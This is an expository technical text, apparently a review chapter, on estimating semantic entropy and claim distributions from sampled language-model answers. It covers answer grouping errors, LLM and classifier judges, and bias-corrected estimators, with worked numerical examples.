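Wang and colleagues propose adding up the string probabilities of all sampled responses. If a model gives high probability to a few answers, the total is high even if those answers differ. The method has to use the raw probabilities, because the shares in a claim distribution always add to 1 and would give every question the same score. In their tests, adding up such shares without first discarding the small classes gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

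The raw total had an AUROC of 0.767 on the full mixture, slightly better than agreement among responses. The two did about equally well on questions with one correct answer. But the raw total cannot distinguish knowledge of two correct answers from uncertainty between two wrong ones, because it is the same in both cases if each string has a probability of 0.5. The method may also suit only short answers like those in MACE, because each long wording gets little probability.

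Another approach is to treat all correct answers to a question as one class. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* uses this assumption to train a model that compares answers, counting two correct answers to the same question as a match and a correct and an incorrect answer as a mismatch. The aim is to stop differences in length from affecting the result. In the paper's test of 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29.

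The assumption is reasonable for questions with one correct answer, and it trains the model to match "1998" with "1 October 1998" if both count as correct. But for the question about headache drugs, it would train the model to treat acetaminophen and ibuprofen as the same answer. That could be acceptable in a score meant only to warn of errors, but not in a claim distribution.

### Choosing a level of detail

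The most direct remedy is to state the required detail in the question. If the question is "In what year did BSkyB launch its digital service?", then "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer because both give the year. If it is "On what date?" instead, "1998" is incomplete because it leaves out the day.

Rewording the question can also change how the model responds. A model that would have answered "1998" may guess a day if asked for one, so its claim distribution may differ between the two questions. A researcher who wants to study the original answers can leave the question alone and give the more precise version only to the judge. This also works for questions from real users, which the researcher can't reword in advance. The researcher still has to guess what the user wanted.

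Nested classes make it unnecessary to choose a single level of detail. Each class at the finer level belongs to exactly one class at the coarser level, as days belong to months and months to years. The total entropy is then the sum of one part for each level. In the example with ten answers, the total of 1.280 consists of 0.325 for the year, 0.618 for the month and 0.337 for the day. The parts for month and day don't measure disagreement alone, because they also count an answer that leaves out a detail as different from one that gives it.

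Dates and places fit well into a hierarchy from general to specific, but many answers do not. "A physicist" and "a German" can both describe Albert Einstein, and neither category contains the other. A drug can belong to one group by chemical structure and another by the condition it treats, so a researcher would have to choose a hierarchy before choosing a level within it.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) produces a finer and a coarser grouping without a fixed hierarchy. It uses several adapters, small add-ons that give different versions of the same model. Each version estimates the probability that two answers are the same. In the finer grouping, an answer joins a class only if the lowest estimate is at least 0.5. The coarser grouping links classes if the highest estimate is at least 0.5.

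Suppose three versions give probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 that "1998" and "1 October 1998" are the same answer. The finer grouping would separate the two answers, and the coarser one would link them. The difference between the groupings shows how much depends on disputed matches. It would not reveal mistakes that all the versions share, and there may well be some, since the versions come from the same model.

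Reporting results under several groupings is useful even without adapters. *Calibrated?* calls the grouping of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. It argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one.

That is too optimistic if the size of the entropy matters. *Calibrated?* converts entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1, then uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose the confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum for ten answers. The BSkyB example would then have a confidence of 0.44 if every detail counted and 0.86 if only the year did. For a correct answer, the squared error would be 0.31 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

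The main results of *Calibrated?* are less exposed to this problem because they come from multiple-choice questions, where the options define the classes. Its open-ended test compares answers to the same questions with and without a mention of the patient's sexual orientation, and groups both sets with the same prompt. An arbitrary choice about how much detail makes two answers different would affect both sets, though not necessarily equally.

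Even a comparison between two models can depend on the grouping. Suppose model A gives the ten answers in the BSkyB example, while model B answers "1998" five times and "1999" five times:

| Details that count | Entropy for A | Entropy for B | More certain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 1.28 | 0.69 | B |
| Year only | 0.33 | 0.69 | A |

Both groupings are reasonable, but they rank the models in opposite orders. A researcher who reported only the first would conclude that A is less certain, although nine of A's ten answers agree on the year and B's are evenly split. As with Dixon's semantic map, the researcher should choose the main grouping before seeing the results, then check whether the conclusion holds under the other groupings.

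## How often the comparison is wrong and what the errors cost

The comparison rule can misapply a researcher's decision about how much detail counts. A *false split* puts matching answers in different classes, and a *false merge* puts different answers in the same class. These errors distort a claim distribution in opposite ways, but the hand-labelled check by Kuhn and colleagues combined them in one accuracy score.

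### What each mistake does to the shares

Suppose a model answers a question about a capital city ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Paris, three mean Rome and one means London:

| Grouping | Shares | Entropy | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | Paris |
| Paris split into three pairs | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.56 | Rome |
| Rome merged with Paris | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | Paris and Rome |
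| Three Paris answers moved into Rome's class | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | Paris and Rome |

False splits spread the probability over more classes, so the model looks less certain than it is. In this example, they also make Rome win a vote. False merges concentrate the probability and make the model look more certain than it is. In the last row, the two errors cancel out, so the entropy and the top share are exactly right even though half the answers in the largest class don't belong there. A plausible entropy is therefore not evidence that the grouping is accurate.

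Even a low error rate per pair can affect many questions. If all ten answers to a question mean Paris, the entailment algorithm compares nine of them with the first. If it misses 8% of real matches, and the misses are independent, it would put at least one answer in a separate group on 53% of such questions.

Mistakes also matter when the classes form a *prediction set*, a list of answers meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, no list can succeed if none of the sampled classes matches the reference answer. If only 40% of questions have a matching class, a 90% target cannot be met. Most missing matches probably occur because the model never gave the correct answer, but wrongly separating a correct answer from the reference has the same effect.

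### How well people agree

Researchers usually check a comparison rule against human judgments, so it matters how often people agree with one another. Bulian and colleagues found 92% agreement between ratings, but part of that is due to chance. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs, and two people who each accepted that share at random would agree on 50.5% of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The raters' agreement exceeded chance by 41.5 of a possible 49.5 percentage points, which gives 0.84, the same as the alpha in the paper. Researchers usually require at least 0.8.

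About 2,500 of the 8,565 examples behind this figure had more than one rating. In early rounds, the raters had to say only whether the second answer could replace the first. This often confused them, so the researchers spelled out what counted as losing or adding information. The raters still had an easier task than grouping sampled answers, because they saw the source passage and one of the two answers was always the reference.

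### LLM judges compared with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers from six question sets. Three people marked each answer against a reference as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). Each model marked each answer twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and the researchers averaged the two marks.

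The people agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801. Kappa also corrects for chance agreement and has the same endpoints as alpha. The best models agreed with the people at about 0.81. Model size was a poor predictor of agreement, since Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.812 and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion scored 0.790.

A model can have a kappa above 0.801 without being more accurate than a person, because a judge whose marks fall close to the average of three people can agree with each of them more than those people agree with one another. Han and colleagues say that such consistency could mean either greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify difficult cases.

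They also argue against validating judges by correlation alone. A judge that always marked 0.3 lower than people would correlate perfectly with them and still give the wrong marks. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those had a kappa close to or above the human level.

Language models grade answers much more accurately when they are given a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) started with mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. They measured each model's agreement with the program by Scott's pi, another statistic that corrects for chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the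 reference.

Other subjects required human marking. The researchers removed the options from questions in two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and marked 800 responses from four models. They spent more than a minute on each response and often searched the web. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators thought were specific enough and had a single correct answer.

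On these questions, recent large models given the reference answer agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse. For the strongest of them, more than 80% of the mistakes were wrong answers accepted as correct.

Grouping sampled answers is similar to grading a response against a reference answer, because in both tasks the judge compares two texts and does not need to know which is true. In this study, however, the reference was always correct, so a judge that knew the answer could grade the response without comparing the two texts. That shortcut would not help with two wrong answers. The filter also removed more than half of the questions, including those with several correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about the questions that are hardest to group.

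*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a check on the grouped answers themselves. In the test, a language model that cannot see an image questions a second model that can. The second model answers each question five times, the software picks one of the five answers at random, and an LLM judge counts how many agree with it. Two experts scored 100 of these five-answer lists and settled their differences by discussion.

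The judge gave the same score as the experts on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. The weighted kappa was 0.79, but this measure penalizes a mistake by the square of its size, so it treats near misses leniently. Judges with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

The average error across the 100 lists was 0.49 points, or about 0.10 in the share of the chosen answer, but nine lists account for 24 of the 49 points of total error. Those nine were off by an average of 2.7 points each, on lists of only five answers, while another 25 were off by one point. The check covers only the size of one class, so it misses cases where a judge gets the size right but chooses the wrong members.

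High agreement on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Bulian and colleagues also trained a small classifier on their ratings, and its judgments matched those ratings well. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) tested the classifier on 1,688 answers to questions about causes and effects. It disagreed with human marking on 702 of them (42%), while exact match wrongly rejected only 102 (6%). The classifier accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", probably because such words have similar embeddings. The judges in the 2025 studies are much larger and newer, but they also need checking on the kind of answers they will group.

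### Where entailment classifiers and embeddings fail

Many methods use smaller tools than these judges, because calling a large model for every pair is expensive. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* argues that these tools limit the methods more than the choice of summary does. Its researchers, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, tested them on answers to NQ-Open questions and then trained a replacement. The table gives the average similarity before and after:

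| Existing rule | Pairs | Should they match? | Existing rule's score | New encoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External embeddings | Correct answer, and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Internal states of the answering model | Correct and incorrect answers with the same last four words | No | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment classifier | Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | 0.29 | 0.80 |
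| Entailment classifier | Correct sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The second test had 491 pairs and the others had 1,000. In the first, the two sentences in a pair might differ only in whether they name Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace as the author of *On the Origin of Species*. In the second, the answers might be "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The internal states are the numbers the answering model computes at the last token, so the shared ending influences them heavily.

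Matching answers don't always score above 0.91. The same external embeddings gave the matching pairs in the fourth test an average similarity of only 0.36. A cutoff low enough to accept most of those pairs would also accept most of the contradictions.

The third result, a score of 0.29, is harder to interpret. The longest correct answer to a question usually contains details that the shortest lacks, so even a perfect judge would separate many of these pairs under strict mutual entailment. Part of the low score reflects the dispute over detail. But the score averages both directions, and the long answer should normally entail the short one. If that direction always scored 1 and the other always 0, the average would be 0.5, so the classifier must also have missed many entailments that do hold.

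### An encoder trained on triplets

The replacement is an *encoder*, a model that turns a text into an embedding. It reads the question together with one answer, averages the vectors it computes for the tokens, and scales the result to a length of 1. The similarity of two answers is the inner product of their embeddings, which equals their cosine similarity because both embeddings have length 1.

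Because the encoder reads each answer separately, 20 answers need 20 runs. An entailment classifier that compared every pair in both directions would need 380. For semantic entropy, the time per question fell from 1.18 seconds to 0.03, not counting answer generation.

Training works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B answers each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times.
2. Qwen2.5-32B compares each answer with the reference and labels it correct or incorrect.
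3. The researchers keep the 1,720 questions that have at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer.
4. For each question, they draw a *triplet* at random: a correct answer a (the anchor), another correct answer p (the positive) and an incorrect answer n (the negative).
5. Training adjusts the encoder so that the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative.

The quantity that training reduces is the *triplet loss*. With s as the similarity of two answers, it is

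loss = max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

The anchor's similarity to the positive must exceed its similarity to the negative by at least 0.2. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, the gap is 0.1 too small, so the loss is 0.1 and training pushes the two similarities further apart. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the gap is large enough and the loss is 0.

The negatives answer the same question as the anchor and often share most of its wording, so the encoder has to rely on the fact that differs. When the encoder was trained with these negatives, a score based on the entropy of the embedding similarities had an average AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.705 for negatives from other questions. Training with no negatives gave 0.650, which was worse than the untrained encoder's 0.679.

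Hoche and colleagues tested the encoder on three text models and three models that also read images, each on three datasets. None of these models or datasets appeared in training. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and left the formula for each uncertainty score unchanged. These are the average AUROC scores over the 18 combinations:

| Uncertainty score | Original rule | New encoder |
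|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of external embedding similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy of one response | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The encoder improved the score in 120 of 126 comparisons. Eighteen of the 126 involve token entropy, which does not compare answers and uses the encoder only to give more weight to important words. Without those, the encoder improved the score in 105 of 108. The comparisons are also not independent, because all the methods use the same sampled answers and the two versions of semantic entropy are nearly identical. The effective number of tests is closer to 18 than to 126.

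Replacing the original rules with the encoder raised the first four scores by 0.08 to 0.12. The gap between the best and worst of those four was 0.07 with the original rules and 0.035 with the encoder. So the rule affected the scores more than the summary did here, though the summary still had some effect.

Removing the question from both training and testing lowered the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop occurred on all six datasets, but about four-fifths of the gain over the untrained encoder remained. The cutoff for a match, which the researchers fixed at 0.5 in advance, had a larger effect. For discrete semantic entropy, a cutoff of 0.3 would have given an AUROC of 0.656, and a cutoff of 0.7 would have given 0.751.

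### Better error detection without better grouping

AUROC measures how well a score predicts wrong answers, not directly whether the classes are right. The encoder also learned from correctness labels. The anchor in every triplet was a correct answer, and two wrong answers never appeared as a match. The encoder could therefore have learned to bring correct answers together without learning when wrong answers make the same claim.

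Such an encoder would do very well on this test. Suppose a model gives ten wordings of "Paris" for the capital of France and ten wordings of "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. An accurate rule gives both questions an entropy of 0, so entropy does not distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. A rule that merged the "Paris" answers but put every "Sydney" answer in its own class would give an entropy of 0 for France and 2.30 for Australia. These false splits would raise its AUROC, even though its claim distribution for Australia would be completely wrong.

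The researchers reply that the encoder never receives a correctness label as input, and that what it learns about matching correct answers applies equally to wrong ones. They give one example: "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France" had a similarity of 0.980, while the same sentences with Paris had 0.975. These pairs share nearly all their words. Wrong answers that differ in length or use different names for the same thing would be a harder test, and people would have to label many such pairs to show how often the encoder wrongly splits or merges them.

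The image questions provide some indirect evidence that the encoder does more than recognize correct answers. It processes only the text, which usually doesn't show which answer fits the picture, yet semantic entropy still improved on all three image datasets. But the average gain there was 0.05, compared with 0.18 on the text datasets.

The large gain on text partly reflects a very low starting point. Semantic entropy with the entailment classifier scored 0.458 on TriviaQA and 0.436 on WebQuestions for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores below 0.5 mean the model's right answers tended to look more uncertain than its wrong ones. The discrete version averaged 0.517 across the three datasets. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, the same measure averaged 0.80 on five question-answering datasets for Phi-3-mini, a closely related model.

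Answer length is a likely reason for the difference. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* prompted models for the briefest possible answer, whereas Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length or form. Longer answers include more optional details, any of which can prevent two answers from entailing each other. If a model adds more details when it knows a subject well, its right answers will split into different groups more often than its wrong ones, which could push the score below 0.5.

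Implementation may also have contributed to the gap between 0.517 and 0.80. The studies differ in their datasets, marking and number of samples, so the gap cannot all be attributed to length. Class weighting does not explain it, because counting answers and adding up their probabilities gave almost the same result.

In the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and switching between existing rules made little difference. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* attributes this to a weakness that all those rules share. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that the rules already worked well on that study's answers, which left less room for improvement.

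An experiment could separate these explanations by applying the encoder, the entailment classifier and an LLM judge to brief and unrestricted answers from the same models. If the classifier did about as well as the encoder on brief answers, length would explain much of the encoder's advantage. Including the LLM judge is important because the published comparison covers only classifiers and embeddings. For now, the evidence supports using the encoder to flag errors in answers of unrestricted length, but it doesn't establish that the encoder produces a more accurate claim distribution.

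### When a model groups its own answers

Having the model that answered the questions also group the answers is convenient, but it risks *self-preference*, a known tendency of LLM judges to favour their own text. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of it in three models that compared responses with a reference, though they did not test responses designed to fool the judge. In *Judge's Verdict*, Mixtral-8x22B had the highest kappa but had also written some of the answers, and its overall kappa doesn't show whether it marked those answers differently.

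Self-preference is less of a concern when every answer comes from the same model, since there are no other model's answers to rate lower. A gap or error in the model's knowledge is more serious because it can affect both the answers and their comparison. A model that hasn't learned that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain may give both names and then put them in separate classes. If it treats KRAS G12C and G12D as two names for one variant, it will merge them, and the grouping won't show its uncertainty about the detail that matters.

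These mistakes are likely to be most common on subjects where the model's knowledge is weakest and its answers are most often wrong. False splits on those subjects would raise the entropy of questions the model tends to get wrong, so worse grouping could improve the AUROC, as with the encoder.

A model can correct some of its mistakes by checking its own decisions. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of answers and judge whether they matched under written rules. In a manual check of 50 pairs, it disagreed with people most often about numbers, for example by treating "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. Its judgments improved when it reviewed them against the rules. Such a review can catch misapplied rules but not errors caused by facts the model never learned.

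A second model from another developer can expose some of those gaps. The researcher can have both models group the same answers, then ask people to judge the pairs on which the models disagree. People should also judge a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, because both models can make the same mistake.

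## Estimating the shares from a few samples

Even if every answer is in the right class, ten answers give only a rough estimate of each class's probability, because a class's share varies by chance from one set of ten to the next. The usual calculation of entropy also has a *bias*, which is an error that remains after averaging over many sets.

### What ten answers can show

The simplest estimate of a claim's probability is its share of the answers. This estimate is unbiased, since its average over many sets of answers equals the true probability p. Its typical error, called the standard error, for n answers is

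√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true share p is 0.7, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.14, and in 92% of sets of ten, five to nine answers will assert the claim. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

Votes are uncertain too. If a model gives one claim a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, ten answers produce a tie 20% of the time and a majority for the less likely claim 17% of the time.

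Entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average because uneven samples lower the estimate more than even ones raise it. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.5, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two sampled answers assert the same claim half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and different claims half the time, giving 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35.

Entropy estimated from the sampled shares is, on average, lower than the true entropy by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) for K classes and n answers. This shortfall is about 0.1 for three classes and ten answers. With true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact average estimate from ten answers is 0.78, compared with a true entropy of 0.90.

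| Number of answers | Standard error for a share of 0.7 | Chance of missing a claim with probability 0.05 | Approximate entropy shortfall, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 13% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.01 |

The shortfall grows with the number of claims. Ten equally likely claims have an entropy of 2.30, but estimates from ten answers average 1.77. Fifty equally likely claims have an entropy of 3.91, while an estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30.

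Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 answers per question on CoQA and found no significant improvement in detecting errors beyond ten. Ranking questions by uncertainty is easier than measuring the uncertainty accurately, since a bias that affects every question similarly doesn't change the order. Ten answers can therefore be enough to flag a likely error but too few to estimate a claim's probability accurately.

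### Counting or adding string probabilities

Counting ignores the model's token probabilities, which give the exact probability of each sampled string. Adding these up by class uses more information, but it can favour claims with few wordings. Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.4 as a single string, and Paris has 0.6 divided equally among six wordings. These are the average estimates of Paris's share, after rescaling the totals to sum to 1:

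| Method | Ten answers | Very many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count the answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Add each distinct string's probability once | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Add the probability of every answer, including repeats | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The second method's estimate for Paris is too low because ten answers usually miss some of its wordings. The third method stays wrong however many answers are sampled, because it favours likely strings twice. The voting experiments by Wang and colleagues probably had the same problem.

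Length normalisation changes the estimate again by replacing a string's probability p with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is p^(1/N) for a string of N tokens. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5, one of them two tokens long and the other eight. Their normalised values are 0.707 and 0.917, which can't be the probabilities of the two answers because they add up to 1.624.

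Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide by the total, which gives shares of 0.44 and 0.56 here. These shares no longer estimate the claim distribution, because the longer answer now appears more likely although the model gives both equally often. They state that counting converges to their standard estimate as the number of answers grows, but in this example counting converges to 0.50 for each answer.

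Both Oxford papers interpret length normalisation as assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalisation had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are usually single words or very short phrases.

In practice, the two kinds of shares can be very close. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared them for five models on four datasets and found an average total variation distance between 0.001 and 0.053 for every combination. Raw probabilities of whole sentences can easily differ by a factor of ten, so this agreement probably depends on length normalisation, which makes the weights much more even. The study found one advantage to using probabilities, which reduce the weight of an extremely rare claim that happens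 to appear in a small sample.

### The formula that Kuhn and colleagues call unbiased

The entropy formula in the 2023 paper is

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ | x)

Whether it is correct depends on what the sum covers. The paper describes the sum as running over the classes that the grouping algorithm returns, and elsewhere uses |C| for the number of distinct classes. Under that reading, every class has equal weight, however unlikely it is:

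| True shares | Average over distinct classes | True entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.06 |

This average ranks the three cases in the reverse of the correct order. If we average over sampled answers instead, a class with a share of 0.9 counts nine times as often as one with a share of 0.1. This gives the correct value, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33.

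Kuhn and colleagues probably intended the second reading. They describe the formula as Monte Carlo integration, which means averaging over random draws, and their example gives an entropy of 0.33 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1. But the printed notation fits the first reading, and the paper doesn't establish which version produced its results.

Even the second reading is unbiased only if the probability of each class is known exactly. In practice, the sampled strings account for only part of that probability. If the Paris class has a true probability of 0.9 but its sampled wordings add up to 0.45, each Paris answer contributes 0.80 to the average instead of 0.11, which makes the estimate too high.

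Farquhar and colleagues specify in the methods section of their 2024 paper that they apply the ordinary entropy formula to the rescaled shares, so each class counts in proportion to its share. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. But rescaling gives unseen claims a probability of 0, which usually makes the entropy too low. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a sample of ten answers has a 35% chance of not including the third claim. In that case, rescaling the true shares of the other two claims gives 0.67 and 0.33, and an entropy of 0.64 instead of 0.90.

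Sampling more answers can reveal only claims that the sampling settings allow. Farquhar and colleagues sampled each token from the 50 most probable, keeping only the top ones that together held 90% of the probability. A claim that needs a less probable token could never appear, so the shares describe the model under these settings, not its full output distribution.

### Allowing for unseen claims

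Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. Species that appear only once suggest that there are other rare ones still to find. The *Good-Turing* estimate of coverage, the total probability of everything in the sample, is

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once. Suppose ten answers form classes of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three classes appear once, so the estimated coverage is 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to claims that are not in the sample.

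*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* applies this idea to semantic entropy through the Chao-Shen correction, also from ecology:

1. Multiply each class's share by the coverage. The shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.35, 0.14 and 0.07.
2. Calculate each class's contribution to the entropy, −q ln q, where q is the reduced share.
3. Divide it by the chance that a class with this share appears at least once in n answers, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.07, this chance is 0.52, so the contribution nearly doubles to make up for similar classes that the sample missed.
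4. Add up the results.

In this example, the correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81. The correction fails if every answer is in its own class, because the estimated coverage is then 0.

The study therefore adds a second estimate of the number of classes, based on entailment probabilities. This estimate equals the number of classes when every match is a clear yes or no and the groups are fully separate. It can be fractional when answers partly match. The *hybrid* method uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the second if no two answers match. Coverage is the number of observed classes divided by the estimated total.

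This definition treats coverage as the fraction of classes seen, whereas Good-Turing estimates the total probability of those classes. These can differ widely. If one claim has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each, ten answers that all give the leading claim cover 90% of the probability but about 1% of the classes. The hybrid method must therefore be judged by its results.

The researchers compared entropy estimates from ten answers with a reference estimate from 100. POTATO, one of their datasets, contains 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the five models:

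| Dataset | Counting only | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid method had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its average squared error of 0.77 on BioASQ means a typical error of almost 0.9, which is large for an entropy. The reference misses some rare claims, so it is probably too low as well.

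The correction can overestimate the entropy when a very rare claim happens to appear among the first ten answers, as it did for three POTATO questions with Gemma-3-12B. False splits have a similar effect. If all ten answers mean Paris, the true entropy is 0, but if the comparison rule separates one of them, counting gives 0.33 and Chao-Shen gives 0.53. Chao-Shen is higher because it treats the misplaced answer as evidence of further unseen claims.

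The hybrid entropy also ranked above the other direct estimates of semantic entropy at detecting errors. But string entropy, which doesn't merge different wordings, and the estimated number of classes both ranked at least as high. So the most accurate estimate of the claim distribution's entropy isn't necessarily the best way to detect wrong answers.

### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian method begins with a range of possible distributions and updates their plausibility as answers arrive. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use it to combine counts with string probabilities:

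1. Assume a number of classes, K, and start with a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a plausibility to every possible set of K shares.
2. Update it with the number of answers in each class.
3. Rule out any set of shares that gives a class less probability than its distinct sampled strings already have.
4. Average the entropy over the remaining possibilities.
5. Repeat for other values of K and average the results, weighting each K by how often it occurred in a separate set of 200 questions.

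The second step already allows for unseen claims. Suppose there are three possible classes, all sets of shares are equally plausible before sampling, and all ten answers are "Paris". The average share for Paris is then 0.85, and the average entropy is 0.47 instead of 0.

The third step can narrow the range considerably. If the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.95, its class has a share of at least 0.95. With three classes, the entropy cannot exceed 0.23, even if "Paris" is the only answer in the sample. String probabilities are more useful here than in the rescaled estimate because this method treats them as minimums and doesn't assume the sample contains every wording.

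The minimum has to include the probability that the response ends. Without it, the value for "Paris" would also cover longer responses that begin with it, such as "Paris, France". Ciosek and colleagues found that the 2024 code had left out this probability, which sometimes made the totals exceed 1. They corrected the omission.

They tested three models on four datasets, using 800 questions from each. These are the AUROC scores averaged over the 12 combinations:

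| Estimate of semantic entropy | 1 answer | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.500 | 0.677 | 0.765 |
| Raw string probabilities, rescaled | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Length-normalised probabilities, rescaled | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.765 |
| Bayesian | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.781 |

With one answer, the first three methods always give an entropy of 0, so they do no better than chance. The Bayesian method can still use the string's probability. Its advantage over the best alternative falls from 0.05 or more with two answers to less than 0.02 with five.

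The method can also choose how many answers to sample for each question. It samples until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so easy questions need fewer answers. (The paper prints this inequality backwards, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) On average, the method needed 59% as many answers as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC.

That is a substantial saving, but the 200 extra questions came from the same dataset as the test questions. A poor guess about the number of classes could matter more on unfamiliar material. The experiments also measured error detection, so they don't show directly how close the estimated entropy was to the true value.

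### Estimating from unlabelled counts

Entropy doesn't depend on which claim has which share. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, use this fact to estimate the shares without matching each one to a claim.

A claim that appears once in ten answers might have a true probability of 0.03 or 0.2. Ma and Yang treat each claim's count as the result of a hidden probability drawn from an unknown distribution π. They find the π that makes the list of counts most likely, without assuming a particular shape for π. If there are k possible claims, the entropy estimate is k times the average of −r ln r, where r is a probability drawn from the fitted π.

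An earlier approach was to search directly for the claim distribution that best explains the unlabelled counts, but the exact calculation is difficult even for 10 to 20 counts. The new version is a *convex* problem, so standard software can find the best solution efficiently. The fitted distribution also gives an estimate of the number of unseen classes.

Ma and Yang illustrate the method with a butterfly survey from the early 1940s, in which 118 species appeared once, 74 appeared twice and 304 known species didn't appear. In a statistical test, the fitted model was consistent with these counts, but a model that treated the observed frequencies as the true ones was not.

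The method helps mainly when there are many classes, so it offers little benefit for ten answers in two or three classes. It also requires either a limit on the number of classes or an extra penalty to estimate that number. More importantly, like Kernel Language Entropy, it doesn't give the probability of any particular claim.

### Beam search instead of random sampling

Random sampling often produces the same string several times. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 4B to generate ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. For short answers, 30% to 50% were repeats. Repeats are useful when the estimate is based on how often a string appears, but they add nothing if the string's exact probability is already known.

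*Beam search* produces distinct strings by extending partial responses and keeping a fixed number of the most probable ones, such as ten, at each step. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each finished response by its probability divided by the total probability of all the finished responses. Repeating the search gives the same result, so the estimate's error comes from the responses the search leaves out, not from sampling.

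Their basic score measures how much the model's possible responses differ from the answer it gave. If every pair either matches or doesn't, this is 1 minus the share of that answer's class, so their analysis also applies to the claim distribution. Let m be the total probability of the beam responses, and let d be the difference between the average score inside and outside that group. Beam search has the smaller expected squared error if

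(1 − m) × d < σ/√M

where M is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of the score for a single random response.

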